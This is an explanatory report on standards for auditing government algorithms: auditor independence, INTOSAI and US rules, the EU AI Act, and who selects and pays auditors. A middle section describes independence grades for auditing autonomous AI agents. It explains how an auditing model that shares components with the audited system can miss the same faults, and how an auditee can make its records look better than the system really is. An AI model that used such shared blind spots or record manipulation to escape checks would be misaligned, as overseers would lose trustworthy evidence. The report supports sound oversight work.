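# Auditing Standards for Government AI: Independence, Access, Representative Testing and Defences Against Manipulation

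## What an audit of a public algorithm is and which standards govern it

An audit of a public algorithm is an independent examination of whether the algorithm meets stated requirements. A public algorithm is a computer procedure that a public body uses to make or support decisions, and it can be anything from a simple formula to a large AI model. Governments use them to score benefit claims, select tax returns for inspection, match faces and predict reoffending. The people affected rarely see how the algorithm works and cannot switch to another provider, so they depend on someone who has the right to examine it.

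Suppose a benefits agency receives far more claims than its investigators can examine, so it buys a model from a software company to help find fraud. The model, trained on the files of past investigations, scores each new claim by features that tend to accompany fraud. Claims above a threshold go to an investigator, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. In one year, the model flags 2,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 300 of them. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, a random selection of 2,000 would have included about 40 fraudulent ones, so the agency can fairly call the model an improvement. But the agency also investigated 1,700 honest claimants. An audit would examine what can't be determined from these totals: who those claimants were, whether one group bore more than its share of the false alarms, and whether the law allowed the agency to use the data behind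 the scores.

### The three parties and the steps of an audit

The vocabulary for auditing public algorithms predates AI, and much of it comes from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the worldwide association of countries' highest public auditors. These auditors, such as a court of audit or an auditor general, usually report to parliament. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), cited as ISSAI 100, defines an audit as a systematic and objective way of gathering and weighing evidence to find out whether conditions match a set of criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party, and the intended users of the auditor's report.

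In the example, the auditor might be the country's auditor general. The responsible party, or auditee, is the benefits agency together with the company that sold it the model. The company knows how it trained the model, and the agency knows what happens to a claim after the model scores it. The intended users of the audit report are parliament, ministers and the public, including claimants.

An agency may run dozens of algorithms, so the auditor first chooses one by risk, considering how many people it affects and how much a wrong result would harm them. The auditor then sets the audit criteria, which are the stated requirements for judging the system. These may come from laws, regulations, standards or good practice, and INTOSAI expects auditors to share them so that readers can follow how the auditor reached a judgement. For the benefits model, one criterion might be that the agency has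 a legal basis for every data field the model uses, and another that the model does not flag honest claimants of one nationality markedly more often than others. "The model is fair" is too vague to be a criterion, because no result could contradict it until someone specifies which groups to compare and what size of difference matters.

Auditors then gather evidence. They can inspect documents, observe staff, ask questions, recalculate figures and repeat a procedure themselves. For the benefits model, that could mean reading the code and the contract, interviewing investigators, and rerunning old claims through the model to see whether the scores match the recorded ones. The auditor discusses preliminary findings with the auditee to confirm that they are valid, and keeps records detailed enough for an experienced outsider to retrace the work.

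The audit's conclusion has a level of assurance, which is how confident readers can be in it. INTOSAI recognises two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states that the system does or does not comply in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest non-compliance. A favourable conclusion at either level can sound like full approval to a lay reader, but limited assurance rests on fewer checks. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, and the gap is both material and pervasive, they should disclaim an opinion.

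After the report, the auditor follows up to check whether the agency has dealt with the findings. Timing matters more for software than for most subjects of audit. INTOSAI's *Guidance on Audit of Information Security* (2026) advises auditors to consider the constant change in IT systems when scheduling a follow-up. If the supplier retrains the benefits model a month after the audit, the conclusion describes a model that is no longer in use.

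### Impact assessments, in-house tests and certificates

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that there is no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and that in a law the word may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. This matters to claimants because an agency that has assessed itself can truthfully announce that its algorithm has passed an "audit".

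An impact assessment is a forecast, usually written by the agency before launch, of whom a system could harm and what the agency plans to do about it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. An auditor can use the assessment as evidence of what the agency knew, but still has to find out what the system did.

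In-house testing measures a system's performance and is done by the people who know it best, but they have an interest in the result and make honest mistakes. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's supreme audit institution, describes a common mistake in which developers verify a model on the data they used to build it. They will most likely report inflated performance, and the model then does worse on new cases.

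Such tests can nonetheless form part of an audit. In an attestation engagement, as INTOSAI calls it, the responsible party measures its own system against the criteria and the auditor checks the measurement. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Suppose the benefits agency reports that its model flags men and women at equal rates. An attestation auditor would check the sample and the arithmetic. An auditor reporting directly might decide that unequal rates by nationality were a greater risk and test for those. Attestation can save work, but it gives the auditee considerable influence over what is measured, which is a serious weakness when the concern is an error that nobody at the agency has looked for. Under INTOSAI's standards, financial audits are always attestation engagements, while performance audits, which examine whether a programme works economically,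 efficiently and effectively, are normally direct. Compliance audits, which test whether an activity follows the rules that govern it, can be either. Algorithm audits by supreme audit institutions are usually performance or compliance audits, according to Beckstrom.

A certificate is a statement by a certification body that a product or an organisation conforms to a published standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, so the benefits agency could hold one and still run a model that flags the wrong people for investigation.

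### Who audits public algorithms

Supreme audit institutions have the broadest remit. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) describes their oversight as external and therefore independent of the body being audited, with results reported to the legislature. In some countries, such as France and Spain, they also have judicial powers to recover misused public money. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports these institutions, lists technology and AI among the subjects it helped them audit in 2025 (*Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Relevant SAIs*, 2026).

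Sources differ on how much technical skill auditors need. Beckstrom argues that auditing the development of an AI system has much in common with any project audit, and that good documentation at the agency reduces the need for specialists. The UK's National Audit Office expects more, saying that auditors should understand the principles of machine learning, know common coding languages, use the relevant software and have a basic grasp of cloud services. They can both be right, because the skill needed depends on the question. Anyone can ask whether the benefits agency had a clear goal when it bought the model, but somebody has to run the model or analyse its records to establish whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. A supreme audit institution may bring in experts for that work, but under ISSAI 100 it keeps sole responsibility for the report.

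Other public bodies do part of this work. Inspectorates each oversee one field, such as policing or social security, and in the United States inspectors general work inside the federal agencies they examine. Data protection authorities can investigate any algorithm that processes personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) gives a method for auditing machine-learning systems and notes that EU data protection law applies to the processing of personal data, not to technologies as such. A model whose only fault is that it wastes public money is therefore outside these authorities' remit. Internal auditors work for the agency's own management and can see a great deal. A supreme audit institution may use their work after checking their competence and independence.

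Certification bodies and hired audit firms work under contract. *Algorithmic audit*, from the UK digital regulators' forum DRCF, considers whether regulators should accredit these third parties and help them get sufficient access to systems. Journalists, academics and campaign groups investigate public algorithms on their own initiative and publish what they like, but they often have only public records and the experiences of affected people to work with. The independence of all these auditors depends on detailed rules about appointment, payment and past work.

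### The instruments

No single standard governs every audit of a public algorithm. INTOSAI's framework has three tiers: principles on the role of supreme audit institutions, the International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions (ISSAIs), and guidance documents (GUIDs) on applying them. A supreme audit institution may write its own standards in line with the ISSAIs or adopt the ISSAIs themselves, in which case it must comply with all those relevant to the audit. The ISSAIs do not override national law. They apply to an algorithm in the same way as to a road-building programme, with no special rules for models or training data.

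The GUIDs deal more directly with IT. INTOSAI's *Guidance on Audit of Information Systems* (2019), GUID 5100, explains how to approach IT audits and adds no further requirements. GUID 5101, the information security guidance, appeared in 2026 and does not mention AI, but parts of it are useful for auditing algorithms. It holds the audited entity accountable for information security even after the entity outsources the work. It also suggests that auditors consider asking for a letter on the authenticity of data extracts and advises them, depending on the risks, to verify that skilled reviewers have searched the code for hidden features. But the guidance is about confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the benefits model could satisfy it and still score claims badly.

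In the United States, auditors work under the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book, issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the country's supreme audit institution. These standards, like the ISSAIs, are general, but in 2021 GAO added an accountability framework for AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each area, it lists key practices, questions for the agency and procedures auditors can follow. The framework is neither a law nor an auditing standard, so an agency does not break a rule merely by ignoring one of its practices.

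The most specific text for public auditors elsewhere is a white paper that the supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published in 2020 and updated in 2023. In *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's Bundesrechnungshof describes it as the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject. It centres on a catalogue of risks and suggested audit steps, with a tool that generates a questionnaire for each audit. In Beckstrom's summary, auditors should ask whether the agency can maintain the model once outside consultants leave, whether it used only the personal data it needed, whether someone could reproduce the model from its documentation, and whether the model treats groups alike.

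The National Audit Office lists the risks behind those questions. Developers tend to optimise a numerical measure of performance and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who own the system may never explain their requirements to the developers. Agencies without in-house skills may take on a commercial model that they cannot maintain or check against the rules. An auditor can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but has to turn to national law or more detailed criteria, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit's own framework for algorithms, for the rule that makes a difference between groups unacceptable.

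The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42006 apply to parties other than public auditors. The Act places duties on those who supply and use AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001.

| Instrument | Subject | Whom it binds | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTOSAI's principles and ISSAIs | All public-sector audits | Supreme audit institutions that adopt the standards | No |
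| INTOSAI's GUID 5101 (2026) | Audits of information security | Nobody (guidance) | No |
| US Yellow Book | Audits of US government bodies and programmes | Federal inspectors general, and other auditors whom a law, contract or grant holds to it | No |
| GAO's AI framework (2021) | Accountable use of AI | Nobody (guidance) | Yes |
| Five-country white paper (2020, updated 2023) | Audits of machine-learning models | Nobody (working tool) | Yes |
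| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | AI systems on the EU market or in use there | Providers and deployers, public bodies included | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Certification of AI management systems | Certification bodies that seek accreditation for this work | Yes |

Public auditors have only non-binding guidance on how to audit AI, and the texts that do bind them were not written for it. INTOSAI does not seem about to close that gap. AI was one of two technical themes at its 25th congress, in Egypt in 2025, but Du reports in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* that the discussion was mostly about auditors' own use of it. More than 60 institutions answered a survey for the event, and 90% of them were planning to integrate AI into their auditing. In a part of the session on auditing governments' AI, the Norwegian delegate pointed colleagues to the white paper, which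 Brazil's institution had by then also worked on. INTOSAI's working group on IT audit has meanwhile chosen cybersecurity audits and remote audits with internet-connected devices as its priorities for 2026–28, according to Outlook Business' *INTOSAI Adopts Cybersecurity, Remote Audits Work Plan for 2026-28*. The development initiative helped institutions both use and audit technology from 2022 to 2025, according to IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026* (2026), and its new programme invites them to build AI tools for audit.

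### The AI Act's scope and timetable

The AI Act matters to auditors mainly as a source of criteria. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to providers who put AI systems on the EU market or into service there, wherever those providers are established, and to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits and several uses in policing and migration control.

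Many public algorithms are not subject to these duties. The Act defines an AI system by its capacity to infer outputs from inputs, so it generally does not cover a scoring formula that officials wrote by hand. Its recitals also exclude tools for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the high-risk law-enforcement category. Even for systems it covers, the Act seldom requires an outside audit before launch, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most uses in Annex III.

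The AI Act's bans on certain practices already apply, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment. The regulation also lets more organisations, including agencies that deploy high-risk systems, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

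Older systems may have even longer to comply. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote before the amendment, gives 2 August 2030 as the date for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use and that were in service before August 2026. The Act's main duties might therefore not apply until 2030 to a benefits model that an agency has run for years. Until then, an auditor can use those duties as a statement of good practice, which ISSAI 100 permits, but cannot report a breach of them as a breach of law.

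### The EUROSAI audit of 2026

Much of the current work does not examine the algorithms themselves, as the largest joint exercise so far shows. Israel's State Comptroller led the exercise, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and involved twelve members of EUROSAI, INTOSAI's European branch. The members came from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They used a common list of more than 92 questions on nine topics, from national strategies and budgets to information security and staff, and published EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) in March 2026.

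Half of the ten countries that answered had published guidelines on AI, though every responding country had an oversight body. Three quarters had guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy, but only two of nine (22%) required developers of AI for public use to audit it for bias before deployment. All reported a shortage of AI experts. Each percentage is based on six to eleven answers, so a single country can shift a figure by ten points or more. The gap between guidance and required checks is therefore more reliable than any one number.

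EUROSAI examined governments' preparedness for AI. None of its nine topics covers the accuracy or fairness of a particular system, so a country could do well on all of them while its benefits agency flagged the wrong claimants. A recent Norwegian audit had a similar focus. Du reports that it found central government did not yet have the prerequisites for using AI on a large scale.

An audit of a particular algorithm must examine it closely, and four requirements determine how far readers can trust the result. The auditor must be independent of the agency and its supplier. The auditor also needs access to the code, model and data, and to the people and documents connected with them. Testing must be representative, meaning that the mix of cases matches the people and conditions the system meets in use and includes enough cases from each group that matters. Finally, the findings must withstand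 audit manipulation, which is any act by the auditee that makes the system or its records look better than the system in use really is.

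## Independence of the auditor from the agency and its supplier

An auditor is independent when they have nothing to gain or lose from the result and nobody with a stake in it can influence their work. Suppose the auditor of the benefits model finds that it flags honest claimants of one nationality twice as often as other honest claimants. The finding would embarrass the agency and its minister, and the supplier could lose the contract, so all of them would prefer a milder report.

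An auditor can write a milder report without lying by drawing a smaller sample, accepting a weak explanation or leaving nationality out of the audit criteria, and readers would have no way of noticing. Auditing standards therefore regulate the auditor's circumstances as well as the work. GAO's *Independence*, the part of the US Yellow Book on this subject, requires independence of mind, meaning that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. It also requires independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no cause for doubt.

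### How auditors lose their independence

The Yellow Book lists seven kinds of threat, applied here to the benefits model.

| Threat | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | The audit firm earns much of its income from the agency, or an auditor is negotiating a job there |
| Self-review | The audit firm helped to build the model |
| Bias | An auditor has strong political convictions about benefit fraud |
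| Familiarity | An auditor's spouse is a senior manager at the agency, or the lead auditor has dealt with the same officials for many years |
| Undue influence | The agency interferes in the choice of claims to examine, sets an unreasonable deadline or threatens to replace the auditor |
| Management participation | An auditor is a voting member of the board that approved the model |
| Structural | The audit unit reports to the official who runs the fraud programme |

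Auditors must weigh these threats individually and together, because several small ones can add up. They apply safeguards, such as taking a conflicted person off the team or asking another audit organisation to repeat part of the work. If no safeguard reduces a threat to a level that a reasonable and informed outsider would accept, the auditors must conclude that they are not independent. If a threat comes to light only after publication and would have changed the report, they must tell the people who received the report, take it off their website and post a notice of its removal. The major changes in the latest edition of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) concern quality management and financial audits.

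Self-review is a particular danger with algorithms, because a firm whose staff can test a model can usually build one too. GAO treats some IT work as incompatible with auditing the same operations, including designing or running a system that plays a significant role in them, or making more than insignificant changes to its source code. In a performance audit, the ban covers only work related to the specific subject, so a firm that built the benefits agency's payroll system could audit the fraud model, but a firm that rewrote part of the fraud model could not. After the audit, auditors may recommend that the agency reduce its false alarms, but drafting management's plan for doing so creates a management participation threat.

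The Yellow Book fits less well where an agency and a supplier share responsibility. It requires auditors to be independent of the party responsible for the subject of the audit, but not of the party that requests the audit. In one of GAO's examples, a government department commissions checks on its contractors, and the auditors must be independent of the contractors. If the benefits agency hired a firm to audit only its supplier, the firm could meet that requirement while depending on the agency for most of its income. The agency chose the model and decides what happens to the people the model flags, so it has its own reasons to want a favourable result. A standard for public algorithms should require independence from both the agency and the supplier, whichever is formally under audit.

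### Protection from the government of the day

Supreme audit institutions are part of the state and do not compete for clients, but a government that dislikes their reports may try to replace their head or cut their budget. INTOSAI addressed this risk in the Lima Declaration of 1977 (INTOSAI-P 1) and the Mexico Declaration of 2007 (INTOSAI-P 10).

The Lima text in INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* calls for the constitution to establish the national audit institution, guarantee its members' independence and set out how they can be removed from office. A supreme court should protect the institution against interference. If necessary, the institution should be able to apply for money directly to the body that decides the national budget. Audited organisations must have no influence over auditors' careers. This rule is hard to meet for data scientists if the agencies and suppliers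 they audit are also their most likely next employers.

INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the current edition of the later text, sets out eight principles:

1. A law spells out the institution's independence in detail.
2. Its head has a long, fixed term and legal immunity for carrying out the job.
3. It has a broad mandate and chooses what to audit and how.
4. It has unrestricted access to information.
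5. It has both the right and the duty to report.
6. It decides the content and timing of its reports and may publish them.
7. It has an effective way to follow up its recommendations.
8. It manages its own budget, and can appeal to the legislature if the money is insufficient.

Under these principles, a minister could not order the institution not to audit the benefits model or to delay the report until after an election. Under the declaration, institutions should also stay out of the management of the bodies they audit and keep their staff from growing too close to those bodies.

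Neither declaration binds governments. The UN General Assembly has only encouraged states to apply them in ways that suit their national institutions, and INTOSAI concedes in the preamble to the Mexico Declaration that no supreme audit institution meets all the detailed provisions. The title "auditor general" is therefore weak evidence of independence, and readers need to know who can dismiss the auditor and who sets the budget.

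Under the Yellow Book's more practical test, an external government auditor has structural protection if it belongs to a different level or branch of government from the auditee, if voters elect its head, or if a legislature appoints the head, can remove them and receives the reports. Other arrangements can qualify if the law provides a whole set of protections, including rules that stop the auditee from abolishing the audit body or interfering with the scope, timing or findings of its work. Internal auditors count as independent only for reporting inside the organisation, and only if they sit outside the line management of the unit under audit. The benefits agency's internal auditors could meet those conditions when they report on the model to the agency's head, but parliament could not treat their report as an external audit.

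A public auditor can also compromise its independence by advising an agency on a system it may later audit. An agency may ask whether a planned algorithm is acceptable, hoping to avoid criticism later. The Lima Declaration allows supreme audit institutions to give expert opinions, provided that these do not anticipate future audit findings and that the administration alone is responsible for accepting or rejecting them. It also recognises audits before the event, which can prevent harm but create a lot of work and blur responsibility. If the auditor general approved the benefits model before launch, they would have to examine their own judgement in a later audit.

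INTOSAI's *Code of Ethics* (ISSAI 130) sets out five principles for individual auditors, one of which is independence and objectivity. It is only a foundation, and each institution is responsible for writing its own national code, so the rules on, for example, owning shares in an AI supplier may differ from country to country.

### Certification bodies and notified bodies

Certification bodies get their income from the organisations they certify. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the firms they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The standards for certification bodies let clients choose and pay them, and mainly restrict what else these bodies may sell to the same client.

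ISO/IEC (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a set of additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces requirements from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses with generic content and, during an audit, point out opportunities for improvement as long as it does not recommend specific solutions.

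The general standard requires the certification body to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. The body may not outsource audits to a consultancy, or suggest that certification would be easier for clients of a particular consultant. It must refuse certification when its relationship with the client poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality, as when a subsidiary asks its parent company for a certificate.

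The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to assess products under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 31*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. By including competitors, the Act also guards against assessors who would benefit from an unfavourable result.

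### Where the AI Act lets providers assess themselves

These safeguards matter only when a notified body is involved, and most public algorithms don't involve one. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in areas 2 to 8, which include public benefits, law enforcement and migration, assess their own systems. Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and check the system's design and development process. The supplier of the benefits model would decide whether the model complies. An agency that built its own model would do the same, as would the provider of a tool that helps police estimate the risk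 of reoffending.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems in fields such as welfare and policing before deployment. Article 43 gives them a much smaller role. The Commission can extend outside assessment to areas 2 to 8, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The 2026 amendments also changed Article 43, and the Commission's page does not yet show the new wording. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) still describes Article 43 of the amended Act as a switch between self-assessment and a notified body.

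Biometrics, the first area in Annex III, has different rules. The provider of a face-matching system may choose between assessing the system itself and using a notified body, which is an outside assessor, if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. If those standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied, the provider may still be able to choose if it follows "common specifications", the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The harmonised standards are delayed, and if neither they nor any substitute are available when the high-risk duties begin, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body. Once the standards arrive, providers that fully apply them can assess their own systems instead.

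The provider of a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities cannot choose its notified body. The market surveillance authority, a national regulator that enforces the Act, serves as the notified body instead. Article 74(8), in the text from the law firm activeMind.legal, requires member states to give this job to their data protection authority or another authority designated under the same conditions, which include legal guarantees of independence. But a police force's supplier that follows the harmonised standards can still choose to assess itself, so the regulator may not examine the system until it is already in use.

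This arrangement protects the assessment from a supplier's commercial pressure. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, these authorities are expected to be independent, impartial and unbiased, but they also enforce the Act with penalties. An authority that approved a police system and later received complaints about it would therefore be investigating its own decision, which the Yellow Book would class as a self-review threat. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that one week before the deadline for naming the authorities, 13 member states had still not announced theirs, and some of the others had left out data protection authorities.

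### Degrees of independence

The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 sets a weaker standard of independence than any of these rules. It applies the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk, to public sector AI, and teams use it to assess their own projects. As Ghanem and Al-Bander describe it, one way to treat a risk is to have the system tested by people "independent from the AI project team", but the toolkit does not specify how independent they must be. A colleague who reports to the same director as the team could qualify. That is reasonable for a tool meant to help teams find their own mistakes, but a team can also cite such a test as a reason to lower its risk score, and someone who later reads the score cannot tell whether the tester was a colleague or an outside expert.

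Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the yes-or-no question with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed the scheme for AI agents, which use software tools and act with little supervision. They think a model that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional model audit. The scheme would therefore not cover the benefits model, but it would cover an AI system that checked claims and stopped payments without human approval.

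| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI components the auditor and auditee share | How well the evidence resists alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account is the only evidence |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider keeps logs and could rewrite them |
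| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signatures and an outside witness expose later changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No component that learned from data, and separate access to the records | Protected hardware also makes it possible to detect records invented at the start |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the auditee's own AI model and relies on the system's account of itself. If either side will not disclose which components it uses, the middle grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must issue the opinion.

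The scheme covers technology, which the older rules ignore. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 deals only with who controls the auditor, so a certification body could satisfy it while using the same AI model as its client. But the scheme's grades are less exact than they look. The paper places notified bodies at grade 3 for control, although Article 43 generally lets the provider choose the notified body, which is closer to the definition of grade 2. The paper also acknowledges that a level on one scale is not equivalent to the same level on another, and recommends that auditors publish all three grades. These are more informative than the overall grade, which is a rough summary.

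### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

The case for the middle column rests on a formula for shared errors. Call the probability that the auditee misses a fault pA and the probability that the auditor misses it pB. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 when they are unrelated. For two parties with equal miss rates, it is 1 when they always miss the same faults. Then:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

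The first term multiplies the two probabilities, as is usual for unrelated events, and the second adds the overlap. If the agency and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, so the share of faults that escape both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. That share is 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1.

If an agency misses 200 of 1,000 faults, an auditor that also misses one fault in five would catch 160 of those 200 when its misses are uncorrelated with the agency's, 80 when the correlation is 0.5, and none when it is 1. The auditor is equally skilled in all three cases, and only the faults it misses differ. An agency might use a large language model to summarise claimants' letters, and the auditor might check the summaries with a model from the same family. If both models misread the same dialect, the check would confirm the error.

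Adding auditors of the same kind has limited benefit. In the same model, n auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds two at ρ = 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, implying a correlation of about 0.44. In the example above, that correlation would let 11% of faults through. But those judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply to auditors.

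The formula is a model, and nobody has estimated ρ for a real agency and its auditor. Its value probably differs between kinds of fault, and removing shared components does not guarantee that it will be low. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson that the paper cites, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Human auditors with similar training could also overlook the same things.

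Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often different audits would expose a fault that the auditee had missed, taking for each audit the kind of fault it is worst at exposing. An outside firm using the auditee's model family would expose 8.9% of these faults, while an internal team with different technology and well-protected records would expose 51.6%. They conclude that using different technology can matter more than having an outside auditor. However, they assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds and the outside firm 90%. If pressure from above cut the internal team's share to 10%, it would expose only 8.6%, slightly less than the outside firm. The calculation therefore supports checking whether the auditor and auditee share technology, but it cannot show that an agency may safely do without an outside auditor.

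### Closeness and expertise

The people who understand the benefits model best are those who built it or work with it, and strict separation prevents most of them from auditing it. An outsider may not know that one regional office ignores the scores, or that a data field changed its meaning two years ago. Skilled outsiders are also scarce. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists a lack of people to conduct AI audits among the difficulties, and governments in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts in 2026. Internal auditors can also help developers correct a system before launch, whereas an external audit after launch may come too late for people already harmed. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

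Auditors can use what insiders tell them in interviews and in comments on preliminary findings without letting insiders decide the conclusion. If an agency's internal audit is effective, the Lima Declaration calls on supreme audit institutions to divide the work with it while keeping the right to audit everything themselves.

Joint teams are another remedy. Supreme audit institutions may bring in experts, and ISO/IEC 42006 lets audit team members pool their knowledge of the technology under audit. For the benefits model, a public auditor who knows social security law could work with a university statistician. The expert needs the same scrutiny as the auditor, since a specialist in fraud detection may well have worked for the supplier or a competitor. The auditor also has to understand the expert's work well enough to question it. The AI Act similarly requires notified bodies to have enough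 in-house competence to evaluate outside parties' work.

Auditors can be required to disclose such ties. GAO asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. Under the general certification standard, staff must disclose any situation that could create a conflict of interest, and the certification body may not use them unless it can show that there is no conflict. This restriction is essential because disclosing a conflict does not stop it from affecting the audit.

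Cooling-off periods address an auditor's past ties to a client. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, keeping people who advised a client off its audits for at least two years is a recognised safeguard. A similar gap applies after a certification body has carried out a client's internal audits. Rotation limits familiarity by moving auditors on after long service with one client. Familiarity is also a concern with the outside assessors whom some AI companies now host. IESBA's *The Restructured Code*, the international ethics code for accountants, provides for five consecutive years away for partners who lead certain financial audits.

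A fixed cooling-off period is a crude measure for software, because a developer's code may be replaced within a year of their leaving the supplier or may still be scoring every claim three years later. GAO notes that auditors who designed an accounting system that will last for many years may still not appear independent in later audits. For public algorithms, the period should last at least as long as the person's work remains in use.

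## Who selects and pays the auditor

Independence rules limit an auditor's ties to a client, but most let the client choose the auditor and agree the fee. Suppose the supplier of the benefits model needs an audit report to sell it to other agencies, and asks two audit firms how they would do the work. The first would compare false alarms by nationality, age and disability in a year of real claims. The second would compare only men and women, in a sample the supplier provides, for half the price. The supplier can expect the second firm's report to be easier to show to customers, even though neither firm has offered to lie.

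Clients who choose their own auditor can look for one likely to give a favourable opinion, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) see little to stop AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass in order to win clients. A firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires therefore risks losing business. Under New York City's bias audit law, for instance, auditors have reason to meet only the legal minimum. Lam, Lange and colleagues all work for a company that sells such audits, so they know the market first-hand but have a commercial interest in it. They argue from experience and give no figures for how much business strict firms lose.

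Other industries offer better evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that car owners who can choose their own inspector prefer lenient ones, and that similar patterns appear in credit ratings, supply chains and accounting. Its examples from AI are two suppliers of hiring software. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit, managed the publicity about the results and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing them.

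### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct test of a remedy comes from pollution control. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant three times during the year, measures pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme's formal safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

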